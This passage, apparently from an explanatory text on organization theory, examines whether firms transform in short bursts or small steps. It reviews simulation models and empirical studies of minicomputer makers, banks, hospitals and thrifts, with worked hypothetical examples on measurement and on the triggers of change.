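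The run with inertia of 0.8 yields the most distinctive prediction, which is that a more inert organization changes both later and worse. Its threshold for change is higher, and by the time pressure passes that threshold, it has impaired the managers' judgement. Fit falls below what it was before the change, and the organization dies. On this account, a severe crisis is a bad time to choose a new course, even though a milder crisis may be the only thing that gets the organization to choose one. Pala and Vennix are tentative about the link between pressure and poor judgement, and note that pressure may sometimes improve how people handle information.

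Repeated shocks cause failure in a related way. When a large shock arrives every year, the organization can't finish adapting before the next one, so pressure keeps mounting and its choices get worse. With two years between shocks, it has time to finish. In Sastry's model, organizations in turbulent environments failed because they had no time to rebuild competence, while in Pala and Vennix's they failed mainly because they chose badly under pressure. Both models still imply that a reorientation needs a quiet period after it. Pala and Vennix think that actual firms in volatile industries may survive by developing routines for change or by falling back on old habits when a reorientation goes wrong, neither of which their model includes.

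The modellers halved the organization's fit at a moment they chose, which limits what these runs can show about punctuated change. It is not very surprising that a model given a rare, sudden shock responds with a rare and fairly sudden change. The harder question is whether bursts would still appear if the environment changed smoothly.

### Bursts without a shock

The theory can produce this pattern in simulation. In the model by Mashayekhi and Tyre, in *Dynamics of Punctuated Organizational Change*, problems arise at a constant rate. Unsolved problems accumulate and lower productivity, and managers begin to doubt their current technology and routines. For a long time, inertia and the need to keep production going outweigh these doubts. Once the doubts are stronger, problem solving becomes self-reinforcing: work on one problem reveals others, and the effort reduces the inertia. The organization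 clears its backlog in an intensive spell, productivity recovers, and the doubts fade. New routines then build up new inertia, and the cycle repeats. The timing of these upheavals does not depend on any outside event.

Harrow could follow the same course. If two more customers each year wanted an interface that its balances lacked, no single year would look like a turning point. The engineers would still eventually redesign the whole product line within a few months, and a historian looking for the cause would probably pick something that happened around that time.

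Theresa Lant and Stephen Mezias produced a similar pattern from different assumptions. In *An Organizational Learning Model of Convergence and Reorientation* (1992), they simulated a population of organizations that each learn by trial and error, repeating what has seemed to work and searching for something else when results disappoint. They examined how patterns of change vary with environmental conditions, an organization's size, its past performance, its search rules, and *ambiguity*, meaning how hard it is to tell what to learn from experience. Convergence and reorientation both come out of this one learning process. Tushman and Romanelli's forces of inertia may therefore exist without being needed to explain the pattern, since ordinary learning could produce long stability and occasional upheaval by itself.

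The pattern is hard to use as evidence for the theory because several quite different sets of assumptions lead to bursts of change, and a record of bursts can't be used to tell them apart. It would help to find a case in which two mechanisms produce the same pattern but respond differently when something else changes.

### The same bursts from two different causes

Juha Uotila found such a case in *Punctuated Equilibrium or Ambidexterity* (2017). He used an NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman devised to study evolution and Daniel Levinthal introduced to the study of organizations in 1997.

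An organization in an NK model is a list of *N* choices, each with two options, such as whether to sell through agents or directly. Uotila set *N* at 20, which allows 2²⁰, or just over a million, different organizations. Each choice contributes to performance, and total performance is the average of the contributions. *K* is the number of other choices that affect each choice's contribution. The computer draws the contributions at random, so the model represents how much the choices depend on one another but not the real effects of any particular choice, such as selling directly.

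When *K* is 0, each choice has a better option regardless of the others, so an organization that improves one choice at a time will reach the best combination. When *K* is 19, changing one choice redraws all twenty contributions. There are then, on average, about 50,000 combinations that no single change can improve, and nearly all of them perform worse than the best one. Researchers picture this as a landscape in which height represents performance, with one peak when *K* is 0 and many when *K* is high.

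Harrow's payoff table is a small landscape of this kind. The firm is on a low peak, with a dip between it and the higher one. If new products and new management had each added 2 regardless of the other, the four combinations would have earned 10, 12, 12 and 14 instead of 10, 6, 6 and 14, and Harrow could have made one change at a time and earned more after each.

The third quantity, *T*, is turbulence. It sets how much the landscape shifts over time, so a combination that was a peak may stop being one.

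In each period, Uotila's simulated organizations make three local searches and three distant ones. A local search examines a combination of choices close to the organization's current one, and a distant search examines one that differs in many choices. Organizations move to a better combination when they find one, so local moves represent incremental changes and distant moves represent radical ones. The model leaves out departmental politics and misjudgments of the market.

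Uotila sorted the simulation results by the number of radical changes in 1,000 periods. With fewer than 4, organizations change almost entirely by increments. With more than 30, radical change happens so regularly alongside refinement that the pattern resembles ambidexterity. Results in between show punctuated equilibrium, with an average of 33 to 250 periods between radical changes.

The landscape helps to explain how complexity and turbulence lead to four regimes:

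- In a simple and stable world, local search climbs the one peak, and after that there is nothing better for a distant search to find.
- In a simple and turbulent world, the peak keeps moving. An organization that searches slowly falls behind, and once it is far enough behind, a distant move will sometimes beat anything nearby.
- In a complex and stable world, local search leads to one of many minor peaks and stops there. Only a distant move can reach a higher one.
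- In a complex and turbulent world, organizations both get stuck and fall behind, so they have two reasons for radical change.

Simple, turbulent environments and complex, stable ones can both produce punctuated equilibrium, and an observer could not tell them apart by counting radical changes alone. Uotila distinguished them by giving organizations ten local searches per period instead of three. Radical changes then became much rarer in the simple, turbulent environment but only slightly less frequent in the complex, stable one.

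Extra local search works in the simple world because organizations can now keep up with the moving peak, so they no longer fall far enough behind for radical change to be worthwhile. In the complex world, it only confirms sooner that no neighbouring combination is better. The bursts in the simple world come from too little incremental change, whereas those in the complex world come from interdependence, the cause that Miller stressed and that Tushman and Romanelli's argument about partial change depends on.

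Their claim that small steps do not add up to a transformation holds in the complex world, where no amount of local improvement leads from one peak to another. In the simple, turbulent world, small steps do add up if the organization takes enough of them, and an upheaval is a sign that it took too few. A manager who responds to trouble with more incremental projects is therefore wasting effort in the complex world, whereas in the turbulent one quicker adjustment would have made a wholesale reorganization unnecessary.

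*K* and *T* are easy to set in a simulation but hard to estimate for a real company. A firm's records don't show how many of its choices depend on one another, and actual interdependence is not random. Harrow's products, for example, depend on its engineers far more than on its payroll software. Still, the experiment suggests that field researchers could look beyond the dates of upheavals and check whether organizations that make many small changes transform themselves less often than others. If they do, as Uotila's simple world implies, speed of adjustment is a likely explanation of their bursts. If small changes make no difference, interdependence is the more likely explanation. Uotila used this distinction to reinterpret a field study of banks.

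## Do real organizations transform in short bursts or in small steps?

Studies of two American industries reached different results. *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium* (Romanelli and Tushman, 1994) found that a large majority of transformations among makers of minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than the mainframes of their day, happened quickly and affected most or all domains of the organization. *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation* (Wischnevsky and Damanpour, 2005) found that quick and slow transformations were both common among bank holding companies, which are firms that own one or more banks.

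### Minicomputer makers and banks

Miller and Friesen had already found that trends within a firm tend to reverse together, which suggested that firms transform in bursts. But a reversal of trends is a smaller change than a reorientation. A firm that has centralized and taken larger and larger risks for ten years may start to decentralize and grow cautious in the same year, while still selling the same product to the same buyers under the same managers.

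Romanelli and Tushman tracked changes in strategy, structure and the distribution of power, which can usually be dated from evidence such as a new product line, a new set of divisions or a new list of officers. Their results supported the three claims they tested. Most transformations happened in short bursts, small changes did not accumulate into fundamental ones, and both major environmental changes and the arrival of a new chief executive influenced transformations. Their summary does not list poor performance among the influences, although it is also a trigger in the 1985 theory.

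This evidence was favourable, but it came from two theorists testing their own theory in one fast-moving industry. Wischnevsky and Damanpour therefore repeated the test in a calmer one, compiling event histories, or dated records of changes, for 50 bank holding companies from 1975 to 1995. If inertia and interdependence were enough to produce bursts, banks should show them as clearly as computer makers do, since banks also have entrenched managers and departments that rely on one another. Many banks did transform in a burst, but many others transformed without one. By the logic of Uotila's simulation, some organizations in a calm setting can keep up through small steps and never fall far enough behind to need an upheaval.

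In the bank study, major shifts in regulation and new top executives with no earlier tie to the company made revolutionary transformation more likely. But severe declines in performance made it less likely, which is the opposite of what the 1985 theory implies. Revolutionary transformation had no significant effect on the banks' later performance.

The regulatory result rests on less independent evidence than one would expect from a sample of 50. During those two decades Congress phased out the ceilings on deposit interest rates and, in 1994, opened the way for banks to have branches across state lines. Changes like these affect every bank at once. If twenty banks reorganize in the two years after a new law, the cause may be the law, but it may also be a recession or cheaper computers in the same period.

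### How short does a burst have to be?

Both studies depend on a time limit. An invented firm, Marlow Pumps, shows how much the researcher's choice of limit can affect the findings. Marlow sells pumps to farms. In year 1 it changes its strategy, renting out its pumps with a maintenance contract instead of selling them. In year 3 the distribution of power changes when the head of maintenance displaces the chief engineer as the person whose view prevails. In year 4 the structure changes when regional branches replace the old departments.

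| Limit the researcher sets | Most domains that fit inside it | Verdict on Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | Power and structure (years 3 and 4) | Transformed, but not in a revolution |
| Three years | Any two neighbouring changes (years 1 to 3, or 2 to 4) | Transformed, but not in a revolution |
| Four years | All three | Revolutionary transformation |

The company is the same in every row. A researcher with fifty firms like Marlow would report no revolutions under the two-year limit and fifty under the four-year limit.

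Records that give only the year of a change also make it harder to tell how long a transformation took. If Marlow stopped selling pumps in December of year 1 and opened its branches in January of year 4, the transformation took 25 months. If it stopped selling pumps in January of year 1 and opened the branches in December of year 4, the transformation took 47 months.

A researcher can guard against choosing a convenient limit by fixing it before looking at the data and then reporting the counts under several others. This shows readers how fragile a result is, but not which limit is right. The right limit depends partly on why one change followed another. *Cascading Organizational Change*, by Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, describes how an initial change in an organization's architecture prompts further changes elsewhere, and treats the whole cascade as the reorganization. Marlow's history could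 be a cascade. Renting made maintenance the part of the business that earned the money, so its head gained influence, and he then wanted branches close to the machines. In that case, a two-year limit splits a single event in two. But if a new owner imposed the branches in year 4 because they had worked at his last company, a four-year limit joins two unrelated events.

Whether Marlow's three years count as a short burst also depends on how often the firm changes. Three years is a brief interruption if the firm had run unchanged for the previous thirty, but if it overturns some basic choice every four or five years, it is hard to identify a stable period that was interrupted. A limit in calendar years ignores this difference, and the problem is worse in comparisons across industries. Four years is a third of the life of a twelve-year-old computer maker but a twentieth of the life of an eighty-year-old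 bank.

### How many bursts would chance produce?

Even if strategy, structure and power had no effect on one another, they would sometimes change close together by luck. Suppose that each domain changes exactly once, at a random moment in a twenty-year record. Let *r* be the time limit divided by the length of the record. The probability that all three changes fall within the limit is

3*r*² − 2*r*³

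A two-year limit makes *r* 0.1 and the probability about 0.03. A four-year limit raises the probability to about 0.10. So if domains changed independently and only once each, about 3% to 10% of transformations would look revolutionary. Romanelli and Tushman found a far higher share, a large majority.

The margin shrinks if each domain changes often. Suppose that each domain has a one-in-five chance of changing in any given year, again independently of the others. The chance that a particular domain changes at least once in a two-year stretch is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, and the chance that all three do is 0.36³, or about 0.05. A twenty-year record contains ten such stretches, so about 38 per cent of firms would show at least one apparent revolution. With five four-year stretches, the figure is 68 per cent.

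The results therefore depend a lot on how big a change must be before a researcher counts it. If every new vice-president counts as a shift in power, changes will be common enough to cluster by chance, even without inertia. If a shift counts only when one ruling group replaces another, changes will be rare and few will cluster by chance.

Minicomputer makers probably change each domain more often than banks do because their industry moves faster, so they would have more bursts by coincidence alone. This could explain some of the difference between the two industries, even if domains depend on one another equally tightly in both.

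### Do small changes add up?

Romanelli and Tushman's finding that small changes did not accumulate into transformations is their most direct evidence on gradualism. Because it is a finding of no effect, its strength depends on whether they could have detected one. Small changes are harder to trace than large ones, since a company announces a new division but not the hiring of two programmers. If half of the small changes are missing from the record, any link between them and a later transformation will look weaker than it is.

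A researcher can also miss gradual change by comparing each year only with the one before. Suppose a firm begins to sell services alongside its machines, the services' share of revenue rises by six percentage points every year, and the researcher counts a shift of twenty points as a change of strategy. The researcher will never record a change of strategy, even after ten years, when services bring in 60 per cent of revenue. Someone who compared each year with the starting point would record one in year 4.

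Two decades after the minicomputer test, Stéphane Girod and Richard Whittington returned to this question in *Change Escalation Processes and Complex Adaptive Systems* (2015), which studies US Fortune 50 industrial companies between 1989 and 2004. Both the small and the large changes in the study concern structure. A *reconfiguration* adds, splits, merges, moves or closes particular units but leaves the overall structure basically intact, as when Dell regularly split its customer divisions. A *restructuring* changes the principles of the structure, such as the number of management layers or the basis on which the company divides its work. Compaq restructured in 2000 when it removed a whole layer of executive vice-presidents, and ExxonMobil restructured in 1999 when it replaced geographic divisions with global ones.

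Girod and Whittington give several reasons why reconfigurations might or might not lead to a restructuring, and theories differ on whether reconfigurations make one more or less likely.

| Theory | After many small changes, a large one becomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuated equilibrium | no more likely | Small changes don't add up to fundamental ones |
| Organizational momentum | no more likely | Each kind of change becomes routine and leads to more of the same kind |
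| "Safety valve" | less likely | Adapting one part of the organization relieves the pressure to adapt the rest |
| Complex adaptive systems | more likely | Small changes can set off others and grow as they spread |

The theory of complex adaptive systems, which comes from the natural sciences, suggests two ways that small changes can lead to a large one. In *accumulation*, pressure builds steadily until one more small change sets off a large one, as when a last grain of sand brings down a sandpile. In *perturbation*, a burst of small changes disturbs the organization, and the effects spread and grow until they cause a large change, perhaps years later.

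Two companies that each make twelve reconfigurations in six years illustrate the difference between accumulation and perturbation. One makes two every year, and the other makes ten in the second year and two in the rest of the period. If accumulation drives restructuring, the companies are equally likely to restructure because their totals are the same, but if perturbation drives it, the one with ten in a single year is more likely to.

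Girod and Whittington found that small reconfigurations predict later restructurings. Under ordinary conditions, having many reconfigurations in one year mattered more than the total over time. Restructuring became markedly more likely above a certain rate of incremental change. Companies that were in decline or had changed their top management were more sensitive to both concentrated and accumulated small changes, so steady accumulation mattered there too.

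These results partly support Romanelli and Tushman. A healthy corporation under settled leadership can apparently absorb a steady stream of minor changes without transforming, much as the 1985 theory implies. Contrary to their view, however, a burst of small changes raises the odds of a large one, and in a declining corporation, or one with new leaders, small changes do appear to build towards a transformation.

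It is less certain that the small changes cause the large one. Executives who intend to restructure may begin by merging a few units as a trial, in which case that year's small changes are the first stage of the restructuring rather than its cause. As with Marlow's three changes, the dates don't show whether a researcher is looking at one event or several. A restructuring also isn't a transformation in Romanelli and Tushman's sense, because it changes only structure. Compaq could remove a layer of executives and go on selling the same computers in the same way.

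Girod and Whittington had also expected highly interconnected organizations to be more likely to restructure, since a disturbance in one unit would spread more easily to the others. They found no such effect, and suggested that managers may intervene in ways that have no counterpart in a sandpile. This result is not evidence for Tushman and Romanelli's view, which could be taken to imply that interconnection damps small changes. If it does, highly interconnected companies should restructure less readily after small changes, and failing to find that they restructure more readily does not show this.

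### Is there a gap between small changes and large ones?

The distinction between convergent periods and reorientations suggests that changes come in two sizes. A graph of how much each of a hundred firms changed over several years should then show a *bimodal* distribution, with a tall hump of firms that changed a little, a low hump of firms that changed a great deal, and few in between. If changes come in all sizes, the graph will have one hump and a tail that thins out gradually.

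Fornaciari, Lamont and colleagues (1993), in *Incremental and Revolutionary Strategic Change*, compared the sizes of strategic changes in 101 businesses over six years. Most changes were incremental, which is consistent with both the short-burst and small-step views. But the distribution had a single peak, with no break between small and large changes. They also expected businesses undergoing revolutionary change to be more likely than others to change on several dimensions at once, but found that revolutionary change on multiple dimensions was rare.

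The absence of a gap between small and large changes matters for every other count of bursts. When the sizes of changes form two clear clusters, a researcher can place the cutoff anywhere between them and count nearly the same number of large changes. Without a gap, moving the cutoff adds or removes firms, so the number of revolutions depends partly on the researcher's choice.

The model implies that reorientations are rare, so a defender can point out that the six years Fornaciari and colleagues covered are a short time to look for them. If a typical business reorients once in thirty years, fewer than one in five would do so in that period, and such a small hump in the distribution can be hidden by the tail of a larger one.

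This reply accounts for the missing second hump better than for the missing combinations. Tushman and Romanelli claim that deep changes happen together. If large shifts on a single dimension are common and large shifts on several are rare, a business can evidently change one dimension sharply and leave the others alone, at least for a few years. Girod and Whittington cite later research in which mismatches between strategy and structure often lasted a decade or more. A company whose strategy and structure once matched can become mismatched only by changing one without the other, or by changing both badly.

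Even so, the results for the 101 businesses and for the minicomputer makers can both be true. Suppose that, of 100 firms, 15 make one large change in a single domain, 5 transform in all domains, and 80 do neither. Of the 5 that transform, 4 do so within two years. Someone who studies only transformations will report that 80 per cent of them were bursts, while someone who studies all firms will report that revolutionary change across several domains is rare, since only 4 in 100 went through it. The 80 per cent figure leaves out the 15 firms that made one large change each, which are the awkward cases for the model.

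### Firms that die and records that end

Researchers can count only the transformations that firms survived to complete, which may make bursts look more common than they are. Suppose that ten firms attempt a quick transformation and ten attempt a slow one. Five of the slow firms fail halfway, when their new products don't yet suit their old management. Two of the quick firms fail soon after they finish. Of the 13 surviving firms, 8 transformed quickly, or 62 per cent, although equal numbers tried each way.

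Including failed firms is the usual remedy for survivor bias, but here it slightly increases the bias toward quick transformations. The two quick firms that failed are now counted because they had finished transforming, while the five slow firms that failed are still left out because they had not. The share of quick transformations rises to 10 of 15, or 67 per cent. Only a researcher who also records unfinished transformations would see that firms had attempted both kinds equally often. If Miller was right that a half-changed configuration does more harm than good, slow attempts should be especially likely to fail before they are finished, and counts of completed transformations would understate how often firms try to change gradually.

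The end of the record also makes quick transformations look more common than they are, even if no firm dies. In a fifteen-year record, a transformation that takes one year will be complete if it starts in the first fourteen years, but one that takes ten years must start in the first five. If firms begin both kinds equally often, the record will contain 14 completed quick transformations for every 5 slow ones, so about 74 per cent will look like bursts. A researcher can correct for this by counting only the transformations that began in the first five years, though that discards much of the data.

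Early exits may also help explain why severe declines made transformation less likely among Wischnevsky and Damanpour's banks. A bank in deep trouble can fail or be sold before it has time to transform. If a rival buys it and replaces its managers, products and structure within a year, those changes count as part of the buyer's history.

### What annual reports can show

To reconstruct twenty years of a company's history, researchers depend heavily on documents the company wrote at the time, above all its annual reports. Companies don't write these reports with theories of change in mind, and a report from 1978 can't be influenced by what happened in 1985. The management scholar Edward Bowman used annual reports to study the corporate strategy of 46 American companies that made minicomputers or peripheral equipment. The results supported his hypothesis that five features, including customer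 orientation, international activities and controlled growth, were related to commercial success, so what the companies wrote about their strategy was informative.

But executives also write annual reports to reassure shareholders, which could distort the dates of change in either direction. A new chief executive has reason to announce a fresh start and credit it with changes that began under the previous one, which makes a gradual shift look sudden. A board embarrassed by a failing product may withdraw from it quietly over several years, so that a real break never appears in the reports. Power is the hardest of the three domains to trace, because a report lists the officers but doesn't show when a group such as the engineers began to lose influence, which may be years before one of them loses his seat.

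Researchers can reduce the distortion by relying on facts that are hard to embellish, such as lists of officers, division names and revenue by line of business, and by checking them against the trade press. These sources still capture formal changes better than informal ones. A formal change often makes official a shift that happened earlier, and a company that makes several shifts official at once will appear to have changed in a burst.

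### The choice of industry

The minicomputer industry is a sensible place for a first test because it moves fast enough for researchers to study many changes within a reasonable number of years. Rapid technical change could, however, force firms into upheavals for reasons that have little to do with inertia. But *The art of continuous change* (Brown and Eisenhardt, 1997) described computer companies that routinely changed in small ways, so a turbulent market does not by itself force firms to change in bursts.

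Regulators limited what a bank could sell and where it could open branches, so for long stretches banks had few ways to transform even if their managers wanted to. When the rules changed, they changed for all banks, so some of the stability and bursts in the bank histories may reflect the timing of legislation. The mixture of quick and slow transformations could be different in an industry without such a regulator.

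The corporations in Girod and Whittington's sample were already among the largest in the United States. Their managers had presumably reorganized units many times, which may be why these firms could handle frequent small changes. A firm of 120 people, such as Harrow Instruments, has few managers to spare for each change, and the same number of changes might disrupt it much sooner.

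## What sets off a transformation: poor performance, a changed environment or a new leader?

Tushman and Romanelli named three triggers for a reorientation: poor performance, major change in the environment and new leaders. Tests on minicomputer makers and banks gave some support to environmental change and new leaders as triggers, but little to poor performance. Among the banks, Wischnevsky and Damanpour found that severe declines in performance made a revolutionary transformation less likely. This is puzzling, since a firm that is losing money seems to have the clearest reason to change.

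### Does poor performance make organizations change or freeze?

In a line of research that Richard Cyert and James March began in the 1960s, managers judge their results against a target. When they miss it, they look first for remedies close to what they already do, and turn to a new strategy only after repeated disappointment. Haveman, Russo and Meyer (2001) use this idea in *Organizational Environments in Flux* to predict how firms respond to shocks. Henrich Greve applied the idea to radio stations and found that a station became less likely to switch to a new programme format as its audience rose above its target.

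A target can come from the organization's own past or from its peers, and the two may differ. If Harrow Instruments earned 10 last year and 7 this year while its rivals averaged 5, it fell short of its own past but still outperformed its industry. If every maker of balances is losing its market at the same speed, managers who watch only their rivals may see no reason to change.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that a serious threat works against change. When something endangers the vital interests of a person, group or organization, they take in less information from fewer sources. Control also tightens, so fewer and more senior people make the decisions. Both effects favour the organization's most practised response. At Harrow, a frightened founder would stop asking the sales staff what customers want, settle matters alone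 with the chief designer, and order a more accurate balance.

Staw and colleagues based this argument on a review of earlier research, including mid-century experiments on people under stress. Findings about individuals may not apply to a company, because its board can dismiss people who respond rigidly. More than four decades later, in *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers often use the theory without keeping to its assumptions. They call for researchers to specify more clearly which threats make organizations rigid and to study the effect over time.

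Missing a target and being in danger of extinction may have different effects on whether a firm transforms. Suppose that a firm that meets its target has a 2 per cent chance of transforming in a given year, a firm that misses it but is in no danger has an 8 per cent chance, and a firm close to bankruptcy has a 1 per cent chance. If a researcher groups all poor performers together, the result will depend on the mixture. With 90 firms that merely miss their targets and 10 close to bankruptcy, the average chance is 7.3 per cent, and poor performance seems to trigger transformation. If those numbers are reversed, the average is 1.7 per cent, and poor performance seems to make it less likely.

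The bank result fits this account, because it concerns severe declines, although the early exit of the weakest banks could also explain it.

Gersick gave failure a smaller role. She thought it could supply the energy for change but was not enough to cause it. Falling profits make people anxious and readier to give things up, but people can't tell from them which of the organization's basic choices is wrong. Alarm at Harrow could lead the company to build a better balance as easily as to move into weighing stations. Gersick's project groups also changed course at their midpoint without needing a failure to prompt them.

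### How two industries responded to new regulation

A change in regulation is a good test of whether a changed environment sets off transformation, because its date is public and no single firm causes it. Haveman and colleagues studied two Californian industries whose rules changed in 1982. They followed 119 private nonprofit general hospitals from 1978 to 1991, and all 216 of the state's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, from 1977 to 1986. Thrifts take deposits and had traditionally lent the money to home buyers.

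The new rules were mainly a threat to hospitals. The state dropped a review process that had kept competitors out, and it made hospitals submit sealed bids to treat low-income patients. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began to pay a fixed rate for each diagnosis instead of hospitals' costs plus a margin. Thrifts faced closer competition from banks, but their new rules were mainly an opportunity. A Californian thrift could now put up to 45 per cent of its assets into consumer loans and up to 40 per cent into non-residential mortgages.

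Haveman and colleagues separated immediate effects from gradual ones by putting two terms in each equation. One switches from 0 to 1 in 1983 and stays there. The other, *t*, counts the years since the change, so it is 1 in 1983, 2 in 1984 and so on. For hospitals the outcome was the number of services offered, out of 135 possible kinds, and the estimated effect of the new rules in year *t* was

−4.09 + 0.807*t*

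The effect is negative for the first five years and positive after that. Hospitals cut services at first and added them later, and Haveman and colleagues conclude that a typical hospital took roughly five years to offer a wider range than before. Recovery may have taken longer, because in their equation about 92 per cent of each year's range also carries over into the next, so losses accumulate. With the same coefficients and everything else constant, the shortfall would reach about seven services in the fourth year and close only in the ninth.

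The thrifts moved in the other direction. The new rules raised the share of their assets in new lines of business by 2.7 percentage points, but this effect shrank by one point a year and was gone in under three years. The overall spread of their investments did not rise significantly at first, because many thrifts cut back their home loans while they entered new markets.

Rules changed in both industries in the same state and year, yet one industry contracted and the other expanded, so the content of the rules mattered as well as the fact that they changed. The hospitals' sequence matches the prediction that threatened managers retreat to familiar work and search more widely later. It does not show that anyone's judgement had narrowed, because a clear-headed manager whose margins had just shrunk would also drop unprofitable services first.

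These changes are also small compared with the upheaval the theory describes. The average hospital in the study offered 82 services, so a shortfall of seven leaves most of its work untouched. Range of services is only part of one of the five domains of strategic orientation, and Haveman and colleagues did not track structure or control systems. Their results show that a sudden change in the rules altered what organizations did, but not that it set off reorientations in Tushman and Romanelli's sense.

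Haveman and colleagues also tested the effect of poor performance by including each organization's results from the previous year, relative to its industry's average. Once the equations included the regulatory terms, relative performance made no reliable difference to how far either hospitals or thrifts expanded. But this measure cannot detect a decline shared by a whole industry, the kind that new regulation often brings.

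Other industries have also responded unevenly to outside shocks. Haveman and colleagues cite research by Anne Miner and others, which found that Finnish newspapers changed such things as their content, language or editors after the authorities imposed prior censorship and after Russian oversight became oppressive, but not after censorship of foreign news began.

Firms usually know that new rules are coming, but Haveman and colleagues argue that they can only partly avoid a burst of change by adjusting in advance, because the law may forbid the new activity until a set date and because people in the industry forecast the effects badly. After the break-up of the American telephone company AT&T, two prominent participants in the proceedings wrote in 1983 that AT&T had clearly come out ahead of the seven local companies split off from it. By 1985 the same two were explaining that state regulators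 had unexpectedly blocked plans to raise local rates, which forced AT&T to pass long-distance revenue to the local companies.

### One strike, three hospitals

A shock that hits every organization on the same day shows how much the outcome depends on the organization. On 1 May 1975, anaesthetists in San Francisco went on strike. Most surgeons supported them, hospitals immediately had to cut back elective surgery, and beds emptied for 30 days. Meyer and colleagues compare how three hospitals, which they give invented names, came through the strike.

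| Hospital | Before the strike | During the strike | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorial | Lean and efficient, with large cash reserves | Spent its reserves and promised no layoffs | Returned to its old strategy |
| Community | Innovative and overstaffed, with little cash | Cut staffing and centralized power temporarily | Returned to its old strategy |
| Pacific | No coherent strategy; experts expected it to go bankrupt first | Closed half a dozen loss-making programmes for good, abandoned labour contracts and laid off many staff | Became a low-cost, efficient hospital |

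All three hospitals changed sharply in May 1975. A study that ended that month would have counted three upheavals, although Memorial and Community had changed only to get back to where they were before. Pacific's poor fit was older than the strike, and its chief executive used the emergency to push through changes that people might have resisted in a normal month. He warned staff that bankruptcy was imminent, and said later that "the strike provided the leverage we needed to cut costs".

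The three cases show that a severe, citywide shock need not transform the organizations it hits. They can't show how often shocks do lead to transformation, because researchers chose them for variety. The strike was also temporary, so waiting it out was a reasonable policy for a hospital with cash reserves.

The regulatory changes of the 1980s were permanent, and more hospitals changed deeply. In the first half of the decade, most independent hospitals around San Francisco Bay reorganized as corporations, often to diversify. Meyer and colleagues later interviewed the heads of 30 local hospitals every six months. In the six weeks before the first interviews, in July 1987, two of the 30 merged, other organizations acquired three, and seven chief executives were replaced. Most of the heads interviewed that summer were still cheerful. A year later, losses were mounting, more chief executives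 had gone, and the survivors were abandoning the strategies they had just adopted.

Meyer and colleagues think the new rules looked fairly harmless but had large effects because they released pressure that had built up for years. That pressure came from surplus hospital capacity, new kinds of insurer, and medical technology that let outsiders take over hospital work. If so, dating the cause to 1982 gives too much weight to the last event in a long series. Girod and Whittington's idea of accumulation, in which small changes build up until one more sets off a transformation, could then apply to a whole industry as well as to a single firm.

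### How a shock reaches the chief executive's office

The new rules also gradually changed who ran these organizations. Haveman and colleagues found no immediate rise in executive succession in either industry. The rate then climbed by about 10 per cent a year among hospitals and 24 per cent a year among thrifts. After four years, a thrift was more than twice as likely as before to replace its chief executive in a given year. Many of the departures described in the Bay Area interviews also came five or more years after the rules changed. The two sources are not fully independent, since Alan Meyer worked on both and some of the hospitals may be the same.

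Haveman and colleagues had expected the delay. Chief executives keep the allies and resources they gathered under the old rules and can defend an outdated strategy or hide early signs of trouble. An environmental change may therefore take years to bring in the new leader who transforms the organization, and a researcher who looks for effects within two years of the shock would miss the connection.

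For thrifts they could also separate the 94 successors who came from inside from the 98 who came from outside. They conclude that the new rules led to more inside successions but no more outside ones. However, the rate of inside succession rose by about 35 per cent a year and the rate of outside succession by about 15 per cent, and both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance. In Tushman and Romanelli's theory, new leaders have the task of breaking with the past, so it matters whether a shock tends to bring in outsiders, but these estimates are too imprecise to show whether it does.

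### Why a newcomer may see what incumbents cannot

In *Convergence and Upheaval*, Tushman, Newman and Romanelli reported that executives recruited from outside were more than three times as likely as existing executive teams to start fundamental change. This is the best-known figure supporting the view that new leaders set off transformations.

Even with a ratio like this, outsiders may lead only a minority of transformations if few firms hire them. Suppose that 20 of 200 firms hire an outsider and 30 per cent of those transform, compared with 10 per cent of the other 180. Firms that hire an outsider are then three times as likely to transform, but they account for only 6 of the 24 transformations.

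Gersick's three barriers to change suggest why an outsider might act differently. Cognition is less of an obstacle to someone who has not learned to see the business through its existing deep structure. A chief executive who came to Harrow from a food company would read the report on food factories, which the firm's own managers ignored, as a sales forecast. Motivation is less of an obstacle too, because she would lose no standing if engineers stopped making the decisions, and she could admit that the last five years were a mistake since she was not running the firm then. Kuhn similarly noted that the people who invent a new scientific paradigm have usually been very young or very new to the field.

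A newcomer must still meet the firm's obligations. She also lacks knowledge that takes years to acquire, such as which commitments customers care about and which engineers would leave. She may see that the firm should change but misjudge how.

Some insiders have much of an outsider's freedom. Greiner, Cummings and Bhambri (2003) observe in *4-D Theory of Strategic Transformation* that boards sometimes promote a "dark horse" from lower in the organization, who is more likely to question the existing order than the next in line. Harrow's sales manager, who had argued for years that balances were a shrinking market, would know the firm well and have little attachment to its strategy. In a simple count of insiders and outsiders, he and the chief designer would both be insiders.

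A new chief executive also inherits a team with its old habits and loyalties. *Executive Succession and Organization Outcomes in Turbulent Environments*, a study of 59 minicomputer firms, therefore treats replacing the chief executive and changing the wider executive team as separate events. Greiner and colleagues found that the successful new chiefs they studied made only minor changes to the team in their first year, mostly by adding people. They describe an outsider whose team learned of his appointment the day before he started. Several members had expected the board to consider them for the job, and he spent weeks restoring morale before he could begin any major change.

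According to Greiner and colleagues, a new leader transforms a firm only when the leader is able to carry out each step, the organization is receptive and the market offers an opening. Because they studied mainly successful leaders, their cases are better evidence of how a new leader carries out a transformation than of whether replacing the leader makes one likely.

### Did the new leader cause the change?

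According to Greiner and colleagues, boards usually replace chief executives after a steep fall in earnings, and the new chief arrives with a strong mandate for change. Firms with new leaders were therefore usually in trouble already, and their directors had often decided to act before the new leader arrived.

A hypothetical set of 2,000 firms, half in decline and half healthy, shows how large this effect alone could be. Thirty per cent of the declining firms and 2 per cent of the healthy ones transform, regardless of who is in charge. Boards replace the chief executive in 70 per cent of the declining firms and 5 per cent of the healthy ones.

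| | New chief executive | Same chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Declining firms | 700, of which 210 transform | 300, of which 90 transform |
| Healthy firms | 50, of which 1 transforms | 950, of which 19 transform |
| All firms | 750, of which 211 transform (28%) | 1,250, of which 109 transform (9%) |

Leaders have no effect in this example, yet firms with a new chief executive are more than three times as likely to transform as other firms. A ratio as large as the one in *Convergence and Upheaval* could arise entirely because boards tend to replace leaders in bad times.

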